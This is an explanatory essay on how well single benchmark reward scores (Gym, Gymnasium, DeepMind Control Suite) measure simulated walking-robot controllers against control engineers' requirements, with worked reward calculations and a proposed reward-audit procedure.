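# How well a single reward score measures a simulated robot controller

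## What locomotion benchmarks score and what control designers require

A locomotion benchmark simulates a jointed robot that has to walk, run or hop, and scores the attempt with a formula. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, test their methods on these benchmarks and usually report one number, the total reward the robot collected. Control engineers, who design automatic controllers for aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, accept or reject a controller by a list of requirements, of which high performance is only one. How well the total reward can stand in for that list depends on what the scoring formula includes.

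### One simulated walker

One example is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Each leg has a motor at the hip, knee and ankle. A physics simulator tracks the positions and velocities of all the parts, which together make up the *state*. At each time step, a small fraction of a second, the controller reads the state (or the part of it that the sensors measure) and sends a command to each of the six motors. The simulator then calculates the forces, moves the body forward by one time step, and returns a new reading and a number called the *reward*.

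The *controller* is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a *policy*, and it is usually a neural network whose parameters the learning method adjusts. An *episode* is one simulated run, which ends at a time limit, often 1,000 steps, or in some tasks as soon as the robot falls. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a benchmark score is normally an average of returns.

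The average is needed because the same controller does better on some runs than on others: the starting position varies a little, and many learned controllers choose their commands partly at random. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field from the viewpoint of control, writes the aim (with slightly different symbols) as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} r(x_t,u_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,e_t),\quad u_t=\pi(\tau_t).$$

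Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the motor commands and $r$ the reward. The function $f$ describes the physics, $e_t$ is a random disturbance, and $\tau_t$ is everything the controller has observed up to that step. The learning method can choose only the policy $\pi$. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over all the randomness.

Summing rewards within an episode lets a good stretch of walking make up for a bad one, and taking the expectation over episodes lets good episodes make up for bad ones. A walker that returns 3,000 every time has the same expected return as one that returns 3,300 on nine runs out of ten and falls early on the tenth, returning 300, but most people buying a robot would prefer one to the other.

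### The benchmark suites

Most of these robots run in MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) recounts that its developers built MuJoCo for model-based control, in which the controller plans ahead using the equations of motion. Recht adds that the locomotion tasks began as tests for such a planner. Machine learning researchers then adopted the tasks, and by 2015 several groups were training neural networks on them.

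They lacked a common benchmark. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) argued in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that this made progress difficult to quantify, and released 31 tasks under the name rllab. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) presented a larger collection from the company OpenAI in *OpenAI Gym*. It included a few tasks adapted from rllab, one programming interface for all the tasks and a website with scoreboards. Gym became the standard, and its maintained successor, described in *Gymnasium* (2024), keeps the same basic design.

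Five of the Gym robots are used often. Hopper is a torso on a single leg. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with six joints, and Walker2d is the walker described above. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions, as does Humanoid, a simplified human figure. In the rllab versions, Duan and colleagues set the same goal for every robot, to move forward as quickly as possible, with penalties for excessive motor commands and for falling. Similarly, the Gym reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large motor commands, plus, for most robots, a *survival bonus*, a fixed reward for every time step in which the robot has not fallen. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, and some versions of Ant and Humanoid add a penalty for hard contacts.

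The other widely used collection, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), keeps every reward between 0 and 1 per step and every episode at 1,000 steps, so all scores lie between 0 and 1,000. The walker earns reward for keeping its torso upright and high enough and, in the walking and running tasks, for forward speed. The cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its speed up to 10 metres per second, so a steady 5 metres per second earns about 500 points, however much effort it uses. The humanoid has separate tasks for standing, walking at 1 metre per second and running at 10, and it may learn to run backwards or sideways. No episode ends early, so a robot that falls can keep earning reward for its posture and speed.

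There are decent reasons to reduce all this to one number. The usual learning method needs a single quantity to increase, and a learning curve needs one to plot. A single number also lets laboratories compare results without sharing code. Gym scores were hard to compare across robots, since 3,000 points on one mean something different from 3,000 on another, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* gives this as one motive for the Control Suite. A common scale makes it possible to average scores over tasks, an advantage that *dm_control* (2020), the later paper on the suite's software, restates. However, most of the publications surveyed in 2021 did not report that average.

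Even before we consider whether the robot walks well, the total reward is a *proxy*, a computable quantity that stands in for what we care about. Tassa and colleagues acknowledge this. They want controllers that do well indefinitely, but they cannot measure that, so they use 1,000 steps instead. Their learning methods, like most others, also use a discounted sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. Training therefore uses a different sum from the one the benchmark reports, though this gap is small compared with the ones that follow.

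### The control designer's list

*Linear Controller Design* (Boyd and Barratt, 1991), a textbook on what controllers can and cannot achieve, begins with what a designer wants. Some goals concern performance. An aircraft should hold its bearing in gusty wind, and turn quickly and smoothly to a new one when the pilot commands it, without swinging far past it. Signals inside the system must stay within bounds, so that a pump never gets a command beyond its capacity and a pressure never exceeds its safe limit.

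A second group of goals concerns *robustness*: how far the machine, its surroundings or its sensors can differ from the model before the controller fails. Parts age, engineers leave things out of their models (sometimes on purpose), and sensors or actuators occasionally break. Boyd and Barratt want a controller that still meets a stated level of performance under a stated set of such changes. The controller itself may also have to meet requirements, such as running on a particular processor. These goals conflict with one another. An earlier article, *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design* (Barratt and Boyd, 1989), lists fast response, little overshoot, modest actuators, robustness and low complexity as qualities to trade off, and notes that analytic methods give the exact form of the trade-off in only a few special cases.

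Reinforcement learning researchers who tried to move their methods onto real machines compiled a list that overlaps with control designers' requirements. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) named nine obstacles in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, and Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built most of them into modified Control Suite tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Several obstacles concern the learning process, such as having to learn from few trials or from old logs. Others directly concern the finished controller, which must handle sensor and motor delays, noise and parts of the state that no sensor measures, respect limits it should never or rarely break, and serve several goals at once. In their robot example, the operators want the task done well, quickly and energy-efficiently, with little wear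 and tear.

Human comfort has no entry of its own among the nine challenges; the nearest thing to it is a remark that a controller must respond quickly if its motion is to be smooth and safe. It belongs on the list all the same for any machine that carries people or works beside them. Put together and applied to a walking robot, the *requirements* look like this:

| Requirement | What it asks of a walking robot | Place in the usual benchmark reward |
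|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | Keep to the speed and heading that the operator sets | Gym: no set speed, faster is better. Control Suite: a set speed for the humanoid |
| Stability | Return to the gait after a small deviation | Indirect, where a fall costs reward |
| Tolerance of disturbances | Stay up after a push | No pushes in the standard tasks |
| Tolerance of model error | Keep walking with a heavier leg or on a slippery floor | None: each task has one fixed model |
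| Actuator limits | Ask no motor for more than it can deliver | The simulator caps the commands |
| Safety limits | Keep joint angles, joint speeds and foot forces within bounds | Mostly absent |
| Energy | Use little power for the distance covered | Gym charges for large commands, a rough proxy |
| Wear | Avoid rattling motors and hard landings | Absent or indirect |
| Human comfort | Move smoothly and predictably near people | Absent |

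Some of these entries are *constraints*, limits that the controller must meet whatever the reward. A penalty is weaker, because a robot that loses two points for overloading its knee will still overload it whenever that earns three points for speed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that respecting safety can matter much more than a high return in many applications.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both fields, traces their different habits to the systems they worked on. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a controller can fail a million times without damaging anything. Control engineering developed around physical plants, where stability and safety came first and the best possible performance was often optional. A control paper was therefore expected to contain a proof, and a reinforcement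 learning paper a benchmark result. In the tutorial's cheetah example, the learning method's task is to make the robot run as fast as possible, with no prescribed motion, while a control engineer would typically specify a path for each of the six joint angles and measure how closely the joints follow it. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues see the two fields converging, and they combine both approaches on the cheetah.

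### Control engineers minimise single numbers too

It would be wrong to conclude that control engineers object to scores. Boyd and Barratt quote a 1957 textbook by Newton, Gould and Kaiser in which the designer's performance index is meant "to encompass in a single number a quality measure for the performance" of a system. The standard example is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. It applies to a system whose next state depends linearly on the present state and command, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and whose target is $x=0$. The designer picks two matrices of weights, $Q$ and $R$, and looks for the controller with the lowest total cost

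$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t\right).$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second penalizes effort. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so this is the same kind of problem as the walker's, except that mathematicians have solved it exactly. The best controller is $u_t=-Kx_t$, where the matrix $K$ comes from the Riccati equation.

A one-dimensional case shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a cart is at distance $x$ from its target and each command shifts it by $u$, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and set $Q=1$. The Riccati equation reduces to $M^2=M+R$, with $K=1/M$. For $R=2$ this gives $M=2$ and $K=\tfrac12$, so the cart covers half the remaining distance at every step, and after 7 steps less than one per cent of the starting distance remains. For $R=20$ it gives $M=5$ and $K=\tfrac15$, and the same approach takes 21 steps. If the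 cart starts at distance 1 and the motor can shift it by at most 0.2 per step, the first controller's initial command of 0.5 exceeds the motor's limit, while the second's is exactly 0.2. Each controller is optimal for its own cost, and the total costs, 2 and 5, don't help in choosing between them.

The motor limit decides the matter, but it does not appear in the formula. Designers commonly use LQR this way. Recht observes that engineers usually have to take the physics as given but can choose the cost function, and that they refine it until the controller meets the specifications. Boyd and Barratt describe the common procedure as informal "tweaking", in which the designer finds the criterion that is unacceptably large, raises its weight and solves again. They add that the effect becomes hard to predict when the designer changes several weights at once.

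LQR has a further advantage over a walking score because its optimal controller comes with a proof of stability, and a high return on Walker2d has no comparable proof. In control theory, a *Lyapunov function* is a measure of distance from the target that never increases while the controller is running, and finding one proves stability. Vernade and colleagues show that the lowest achievable remaining cost in LQR is such a function, because it drops at each step by exactly the cost just incurred. The optimal controller is therefore stable for the model used to design it, though it can still fail when that model is slightly wrong.

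### Judging a controller and ranking methods

Benchmark designers cannot adjust weights in this way, because a benchmark is meant for comparing results. Brockman and colleagues promised a new version number for any change to a Gym task, since results from before and after the change would not be comparable.

A score can be used to judge whether a particular controller, meaning one set of network parameters, is fit to run a machine. It can also be used to rank learning methods by whether they find high-return controllers and how much practice they need. The Gym scoreboards were for ranking methods. Brockman and colleagues asked for two measurements, the average return after training and the amount of experience it took to get there. They warned that anyone can raise final performance by spending more on computing, which turns the comparison into one of budgets. Recht doubts that "best" has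 a settled meaning even when ranking methods, because one method may cross a threshold with the least data while another scores highest on a fixed amount of data.

A crude reward may be good enough for ranking methods. If every method is scored with the same formula, the one that reliably scores higher has shown some skill at optimisation, even if nobody would want the resulting gait in a real robot. The omissions in the table above then do limited harm, as long as the ranking would stay much the same under a better formula, which needs checking. The same omissions can make the score unfit for judging a controller, because nobody has tested the missing requirements.

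Benchmarks also score things that control designers don't need. In 2016, Duan and colleagues reported performance as the average return over all training episodes, including early failures. If one method reaches a return of 3,000 almost at once and stays there, while a second climbs steadily from 0 to 4,000, the first averages about 3,000 and the second about 2,000, even though the second ends with the higher-scoring controller. The average makes sense as a measure of how quickly a method learns, but in this example it would lead an engineer to install the wrong controller, even if return were all that mattered. Published scores usually also average over several *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Each seed produces a different controller, so the one an engineer installs may score well above or below the reported average.

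## Working out what the reward formula pays for

Most locomotion rewards in the standard benchmarks are a line or two long, and their publishers document the weights. Before training anything, a designer can use the formula and weights to estimate what a robot would score for standing still and how much extra speed would make up for a fall, and to see which requirements don't affect the score.

### Three formulas from Gymnasium

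Gymnasium's documentation has a page for each robot. For the current versions, Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, Gymnasium's *Hopper* and Gymnasium's *Humanoid* give these rewards per time step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{HalfCheetah:}\quad & r = v - 0.1\sum_i a_i^2\\
\text{Hopper:}\quad & r = 1 + v - 0.001\sum_i a_i^2\\
\text{Humanoid:}\quad & r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\sum_i a_i^2 - c
\end{aligned}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_i$ is the command to motor $i$. The constants 1 and 5 are the survival bonuses. The last term, $c$, penalises hard contacts. It equals $5\times10^{-7}$ times the sum of the squared contact forces, capped at 10.

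The rules for ending an episode matter as much as the weights, because a robot gets no more reward once a fall ends its episode. Hopper's episode ends when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Humanoid's ends when the torso is less than 1 metre or more than 2 metres above the ground, whatever its angle. HalfCheetah's always runs for the full 1,000 steps.

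The weights are hard to compare as they stand, since the time steps differ in length (0.05 seconds for HalfCheetah, 0.008 for Hopper and 0.015 for Humanoid) and so do the motors' ranges. Some multiplication puts them on a common footing:

| Over a full episode of 1,000 steps | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 50 s | 8 s | 15 s |
| Points per metre of forward progress | 20 | 125 | 83 |
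| Standing still, before the charge for commands | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving at 1 m/s, before the charge for commands | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,250 |
| Largest possible charge for commands | 600 | 3 | 272 |

The bottom row assumes that every motor is at its limit on every step. HalfCheetah has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so the effort penalty can reach 0.6 per step, which cancels the reward for going 0.6 metres per second faster. Humanoid has 17 motors with a limit of 0.4, so its penalty can reach 0.272 per step. On Hopper the penalty never exceeds 0.003, so it has little practical effect: running all three motors at their limits raises the score if the robot goes more than 3 millimetres per second faster as a result.

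The two middle rows show that the reward for standing still differs between the three tasks. On HalfCheetah, a robot that stands still receives no reward. On Hopper, it receives half as much as it would for moving at 1 metre per second, and on Humanoid it receives 80 per cent as much.

### Requirements with no term

None of the formulas has a term for a set speed, joint limits, smooth motion, slipping feet or posture. HalfCheetah, which also has no fall rule, therefore earns the same reward for a given speed and effort whether it is upright or upside down. Heading affects the reward only indirectly, because the robot loses forward speed when it turns away. The squared command misses part of the energy used, because the power a motor draws also depends on how fast the joint is turning.

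A designer could not add tolerance of pushes or of model errors as one more term, because the simulation itself would have to change.

A term in the reward formula may be missing from the score because of a bug. According to Gymnasium, Humanoid's contact penalty was always zero in version 4 for this reason, and version 5 restored it. Version 5 also fixed a bug that added the survival bonus on every step, even when the robot had fallen. That bug hardly matters under the default settings, because the episode ends when the robot falls and the score gains only one extra bonus. The software reports each reward term separately, so anyone can check which terms are being counted.

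Reward formulas for controllers meant for real machines usually have more terms. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram four-legged robot whose reward includes deductions for foot slip, torque and changes in the command, plus a separate group of terms for safety limits. The robot receives at most 3.0 per step for keeping to the commanded speed and 0.2 for staying upright, one-fifteenth of that maximum. On Humanoid, the bonus for staying upright equals the reward for running at 4 metres per second.

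### What standing still earns on Humanoid

Under this weighting, a Humanoid that runs and then falls can score nearly the same as one that stands still. Running at 4 metres per second earns 10 points per step, so a Humanoid that falls halfway through the 1,000-step episode ends up with 5,000. One that stands still throughout earns 5 points per step, minus a penalty for the commands that keep it upright. That penalty cannot exceed 272 over the episode, so standing still scores between 4,728 and 5,000, apart from any contact penalty.

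Researchers often report how much training a method needs to reach a threshold score. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) cites published thresholds for Humanoid that include 2,500 and 5,280, and uses 6,000, which had already been used elsewhere. A robot can score 2,500 by standing for half the episode and then collapsing.

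The other two thresholds require some movement, and the formula shows how much. Suppose the robot stays up for the whole episode, and write $S$ for its score and $C$ for the total charge for commands. Then, leaving contact penalties aside,

$$\bar v = \frac{S - 5000 + C}{1250}.$$

The conversion is valid only if the version that produced the scores used the same weights. These scores come from Humanoid-v1, and the formula above is for v5. However, Gym's *Humanoid*, an older documentation page whose version history runs from v0 to v4, lists the same bonus of 5, speed coefficient of 1.25 and time step. The lower figures below assume no penalty for commands, and the higher ones assume the largest possible penalty.

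| Score | Average speed | Distance in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,280 | 0.22 to 0.44 m/s | 3.4 to 6.6 m |
| 6,000 | 0.80 to 1.02 m/s | 12 to 15 m |
| 11,600 | 5.3 to 5.5 m/s | 79 to 82 m |

The first is a shuffle, the second a slow walk, and the third a fast run. The best controllers that Mania and colleagues trained averaged over 11,500, which requires real locomotion, whatever it looked like. Mania and colleagues note that a robot that stands still and then falls forward at the last moment can score above 5,000. At the rate in the first table, moving half a metre forward in the fall would add about 42 points, but reaching the lower threshold of 5,280 takes more than 3 metres. Meeting that threshold is therefore some evidence of locomotion, although a robot that stays where it is can earn about 95 per cent of it.

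The speeds are also rough estimates because an average score may mix fast runs with early falls. The individual reward terms, or the distance covered in each run, would show whether it does.

### Too small a bonus and too large a bonus

Benchmark designers have a reason to keep the survival bonus, because without it Hopper can score higher by falling over than by standing still. If Hopper topples forward without bending from its starting height of 1.25 metres, its torso moves about a quarter of a metre before it reaches the 11-degree limit, which earns 31 points for progress. Standing still earns nothing. With a bonus of 1 per step, standing earns 1,000 points, while a fall that takes a whole second earns 156, made up of 31 for progress and 125 from the bonus.

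In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained controllers for Walker2D, the planar two-legged robot, in its version for a different physics simulator, PyBullet. They used bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, with ten random seeds for each, then scored all the controllers without any bonus to make the results comparable. The default bonus of 1 did much better than either alternative. With no bonus, a basic walk was too hard to discover, and learning got stuck in falling forward. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but never stepped forward.

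A short calculation makes the second failure less surprising. Suppose a beginner can walk at speed $v$, with a speed weight of 1, but falls after $T$ steps, while it could stand for all $N$ steps of the episode. Ignoring the charge for commands, walking pays better only if

$$T(b+v) > Nb,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{T}{N} > \frac{b}{b+v},$$

where $b$ is the bonus. At 1 metre per second and a bonus of 1, the beginner has to stay up for half the episode before walking is worthwhile. A bonus of 5 raises that to five sixths, or 833 steps out of 1,000. Training usually discounts later rewards, which makes the condition easier to meet: with the discount factor of 0.99 that Reda and colleagues used, the break-even points fall to about 69 and 178 steps. The larger bonus still asks for a far better beginner.

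Both failures are *local optima*, behaviours that no small change improves, even though a very different behaviour would score higher. For example, a standing robot that leans a little or lifts a foot usually falls sooner.

How bad the trap is also depends on the learning method and on what the controller's outputs represent. Mania and colleagues ran into it with the default bonuses and subtracted them during training, the opposite of what Reda and colleagues' results would support. Their controllers issued commands without randomness, and they suspected that the bonuses were designed to help controllers with random commands, since those commands keep a robot moving anyway. Reda and colleagues found that the trap was worse when the controller chose target joint angles and a simple feedback rule set the torques, because a single constant set of angles can hold the robot upright. They had to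 start training from more varied poses to overcome it.

The problem persists with newer methods. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that controllers trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. To prevent this, it adds a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed, so the robot can slow down for a climb without losing the bonus, but cannot stop.

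### Why a bell-shaped reward lets the robot drift

Robots that have to obey an operator need a reward for keeping to a commanded speed. The common choice is bell-shaped. If $c$ is now the commanded speed and $v$ the actual one, the robot earns

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-v)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), for instance, uses this form with a width of 0.5 for several commercial legged robots.

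The bell shape causes trouble when the command is to stand still. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) analyses this case and reports what happened on a simulated humanoid built from the robot's design files, 1.91 metres tall and weighing 69 kilograms. The learned controller sets 11 joints, five in each leg and one that twists the waist, 50 times a second. Separate drives move the arms and neck. Bora trained the controller on a laptop with 2,048 simulated copies running in parallel, over rough ground and with random pushes, adding skills in four stages that took about 14 hours in total. The results all come from simulation and a single random seed, so they show what can happen to a controller but not how often.

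With a command of zero, the reward at a slow drift $v$ is approximately

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\approx 1-\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the speed, so it is tiny at low speeds. At a width of 0.5, drifting at 0.05 metres per second reduces the reward by 1 per cent, and drifting at 0.1 reduces it by 4 per cent. At 0.2 metres per second the robot still receives $\exp(-0.16)$, or 0.85, although it would drift 12 metres in a minute when the operator wanted it to stay put.

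This would be harmless if drifting had no advantage. But stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, and then the robot gains a little elsewhere in the reward. Suppose the gain is $kv$, in proportion to the speed. The total is $1 - v^2/\sigma^2 + kv$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best speed,

$$v^* = \frac{k\sigma^2}{2}.$$

For any positive $k$, the best speed is above zero. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=0.5$, it is about 0.06 metres per second. More training won't remove this drift, because the formula rewards it most. A controller that Bora trained with the bell-shaped term alone crept forward on every command to stand.

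A narrower bell curve makes the drift smaller, since $v^*$ shrinks with $\sigma^2$, but the top stays flat and the sides become very steep. *Around the World* uses 0.005 where this formula has $\sigma^2$, so an error of 0.2 metres per second gets almost no reward. A controller early in training whose speed is off by more than that has almost no slope to follow.

Bora instead adds a penalty proportional to speed, $-\lambda|v|$. Unlike the bell, which is flat near zero, this penalty has a definite slope there. Moving forward from rest now changes the reward at the rate $k-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is larger than $k$. Moving backward lowers the reward even faster, so standing still becomes at least a local maximum of the reward. Bora used a weight of 1.5 and measured a remaining drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. The penalty applies only while the command is zero, because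 otherwise it would discourage walking.

The reward is just as flat around any commanded speed. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second loses 4 per cent for walking at 0.9, and whether the slower speed matters depends on the job.

### A joint that nobody rewarded

The same humanoid's waist shows what happens when the reward has no term for a requirement. Bora had reused a reward configuration from a different robot, one that turns by rotating its hips, and for that reason removed the penalty on the waist joint for training on rough ground. The reward then had no term for the waist angle, and the controller turned the waist to its mechanical limit of 45 degrees and kept it there on every step.

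The twisted controller, which makes the robot walk with its upper body turned halfway to the side, had better logged statistics than the corrected one. Its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected controller, and it fell in 2.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 5.3 per cent.

The mechanism resembles the drift. A joint angle with no reward term of its own still affects the rest of the reward a little, perhaps through balance. If turning the waist one way slightly increases the reward at every angle, the best angle is the joint's limit. If that increase is $k$ per radian and the reward also includes a penalty $-\mu(q-q_0)^2$, where $q$ is the waist angle and $q_0$ is its resting value, the waist settles $k/(2\mu)$ from $q_0$. With $k=0.1$ and $\mu=0.5$, this is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

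The two reward totals come from different formulas, one with a waist term and one without, so part of the difference between them may come from the formulas rather than the robot's behavior. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports this problem in a series of experiments on a four-legged robot, where the total reward varied with the weights although the tracking score, divided by its weight, stayed at about 0.88. The fall rate is better evidence because it does not depend on the weights. This robot may well balance better with a twisted waist, at least in the one training run for each version. If so, the learning method found a real improvement by the measures it had, and the fault was that nobody had written down the requirement that the robot face the way it walks.

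In the final version, Bora made the waist angle a command, like the walking speed. The target varies within 0.7 radians either side of centre and is zero half the time. The reward for matching it follows a bell curve with a width of 0.2. The average error at the end of each training stage was around 0.06 radians, or 3 to 4 degrees. At that error the controller still gets about 90 per cent of the maximum reward, so some of the remaining inaccuracy may come from the same flat top of the curve that caused the drift.

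Listing the reward terms that mention each of the 11 joints would have shown, without a simulator, that the waist was at risk, because it was the only joint with no term. The same list for the three Gymnasium robots would show no terms for any joint angle, apart from the fall rules for Hopper and Humanoid, which concern only the torso.

### The audit as a procedure

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight checks like these and applies them to 19 publications on learned driving. It finds several kinds of faulty design that recur across the field. For each of the ten papers it examined most closely, establishing the reward formula typically required detailed correspondence with the people who wrote the paper.

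Scoring a few trivial behaviours is perhaps the most useful way to check a reward formula for walking robots. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, luckeciano, an entrant in a simulated walking competition, warns the organisers that the positive reward comes from staying alive and from the duration of footsteps, so a controller could earn it without going anywhere. The first version of the argument was wrong about the target speed at the starting position. After a question from an organiser, luckeciano printed the separate reward terms from a test in which the robot took one long footstep and scored 47, losing only about 10 to effort and deviation from the target speed. The objection still held after the correction, and the printed terms supported it much more convincingly than the original reasoning had.

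Calculating what a formula rewards covers only the behaviours that somebody thinks of. *CriticHack* (2026) proposes an additional check for robots that already have a partly working controller. The designer runs that controller, labels each run as a success or a failure, and checks whether the proposed reward gives failures suspiciously high scores. This took between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one full training. Across nine studies in which a robot might handle the wrong object, learned rewards that failed the check led to more wrong-object runs after training than the true reward did, and those that passed did not. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The check is less useful for a walker trained from scratch, because its first controller only falls and provides no successes to compare.

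For a locomotion reward, the whole audit might go like this:

1. Get the formula, the weights, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode, all for the exact version in use. Print the separate terms from one run to confirm that the software computes them.
2. Convert every term into the same unit, such as metres per second of speed, and note what a fall, a metre of progress and full effort are each worth.
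3. Write the requirements in one column and the reward terms that affect them in another. Do the same for every joint that the controller moves, and look for empty rows.
4. Calculate the score for standing still, for falling forward at once, for standing and then falling at the end, for one long step, and for holding any constant command. Compare these with the threshold for success and with the score of a modest but genuine walk.
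5. For each bell-shaped term, calculate what it pays at an error that would be unacceptable. If the answer is close to the maximum, add a cost in proportion to the error or narrow the bell.
6. If a partly working controller exists, score a batch of its runs and see whether any failures outscore the successes.

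## Watching what high-scoring controllers do

A designer who has audited the reward formula still has to watch what the trained controller does. When a controller scores well but moves strangely, there are three usual explanations. The reward may omit something the designer wanted, so the strange motion is the best one under the formula. Training may have ended at a local optimum, without finding the intended motion, which would score higher. Or the simulator may allow something that a real machine could not do.

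The remedies differ. Better optimisation can get a controller out of a local optimum, but under a faulty reward it tends to produce more of the unwanted behaviour. Neither a new reward nor more training will repair the physics. Some tests help to tell the cases apart:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits something | Score the intended motion with the same formula | The strange motion scores higher, in a second simulator too |
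| Local optimum | Train again from other seeds, other starting poses or a working controller | Some runs find a better motion and score higher |
| The simulator permits the implausible | Rerun the same controller with a shorter time step or in another simulator | The motion falls apart, or its score does |

The explanations can overlap, and a failure in a second simulator is hard to interpret because the controller may simply be fragile. A success is easier to interpret. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) reran all its final humanoid controllers in a separate MuJoCo environment with different contact models and motor responses. The controller trained with the paper's proposed method crossed a course of stairs and stepping stones, so its gait evidently did not depend on quirks of the training simulator.

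### Random search over linear controllers

The 2018 study by Mania and colleagues, which produced the Humanoid scores above 11,500, used a learning method simple enough to describe completely. The controller has no neural network and no memory. It multiplies the current sensor readings by a fixed table of numbers, $M$:

$$u_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{s_j}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the command to motor $i$ and $x_j$ is reading $j$, while $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the average and standard deviation of that reading over training so far. Hopper has 11 readings and 3 motors, so its table has 33 entries. Training starts with every entry at zero and repeats these steps:

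1. Draw $N$ random tables $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$, with each entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each one, run an episode with $M+\nu\delta_k$ and another with $M-\nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Record the two returns, $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Keep the $b$ directions whose better episode scored highest, and discard the others.
4. Move the table towards the changes that helped:

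$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+-r_k^-\right)\delta_k.$$

5. Update the averages and standard deviations of the readings, and start again.

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ returns in the sum. Suppose $b=1$ and the two episodes return 1,200 and 1,000. The difference is 200 and the standard deviation is 100, so the table moves by $2\alpha\delta$. Returns of 12,000 and 10,000 would move it by the same amount.

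This scaling matters on Humanoid because returns vary much more late in training, when a small change to a good controller can make the robot fall early. Without the scaling, steps at iteration 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. Mania and colleagues could not train Humanoid at all without normalising the readings. Discarding the weaker directions cut the episodes needed on Walker2d from about 90,000 to 24,000.

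The method uses only the total reward for each episode, after Mania and colleagues have subtracted the survival bonuses, so it optimises something very close to the benchmark score. It does not use the equations of motion or the rewards of individual steps.

### The gaits behind the record

The best Humanoid controller had an average return of 11,600, and the best Walker2d controller had 11,389. Both were well above any result that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. The method did less well on HalfCheetah, where its best score was 6,722, compared with about 11,500 for soft actor-critic, a neural-network method.

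Random search needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method, so Mania and colleagues could repeat the training with 100 random seeds per task, keeping the other settings fixed. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d, one of the two tasks on which it held the record.

Some of the unsuccessful seeds were slow and would have reached a high score with more training, while others led to local optima. On Humanoid, the slower seeds produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Other seeds reached higher scores with the same settings and reward formula, so a local optimum is the best explanation of these gaits. The reward also contributed, because it has no term for using both legs or facing the direction of travel. A humanoid that walks backwards along the track gets the same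 reward for its speed as one that walks forwards.

In a blog post about the study, Recht showed four gaits that scored above the usual Humanoid threshold of 6,000, and none looked realistic. Even the record controller, which scored 11,600, had "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality". This gait may also be a local optimum, since nobody knows the highest possible return on Humanoid, as Mania and colleagues point out. But nobody had a better gait to compare it with, and the reward has no posture term that would have lowered its score.

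The simulator may also have helped. When a real foot lands, the force on it jumps almost instantly from zero to a large value, and Recht notes that these jumps are what make legged locomotion hard. MuJoCo smooths them to run fast. A gait could depend on that smoothing, for instance by pushing off while a foot is still sinking slightly into the floor. Running the controller in a second simulator with stiffer contacts would help determine whether this gait did.

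Recht concluded that the MuJoCo tasks were easy, and that getting a simulated robot to walk does not mean a real one will. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of the study, Mania, Guy and Recht came to the "uncomfortable conclusion" that the usual evaluations were not enough to tell whether a method was solving the problem under study.

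### A HalfCheetah on its back

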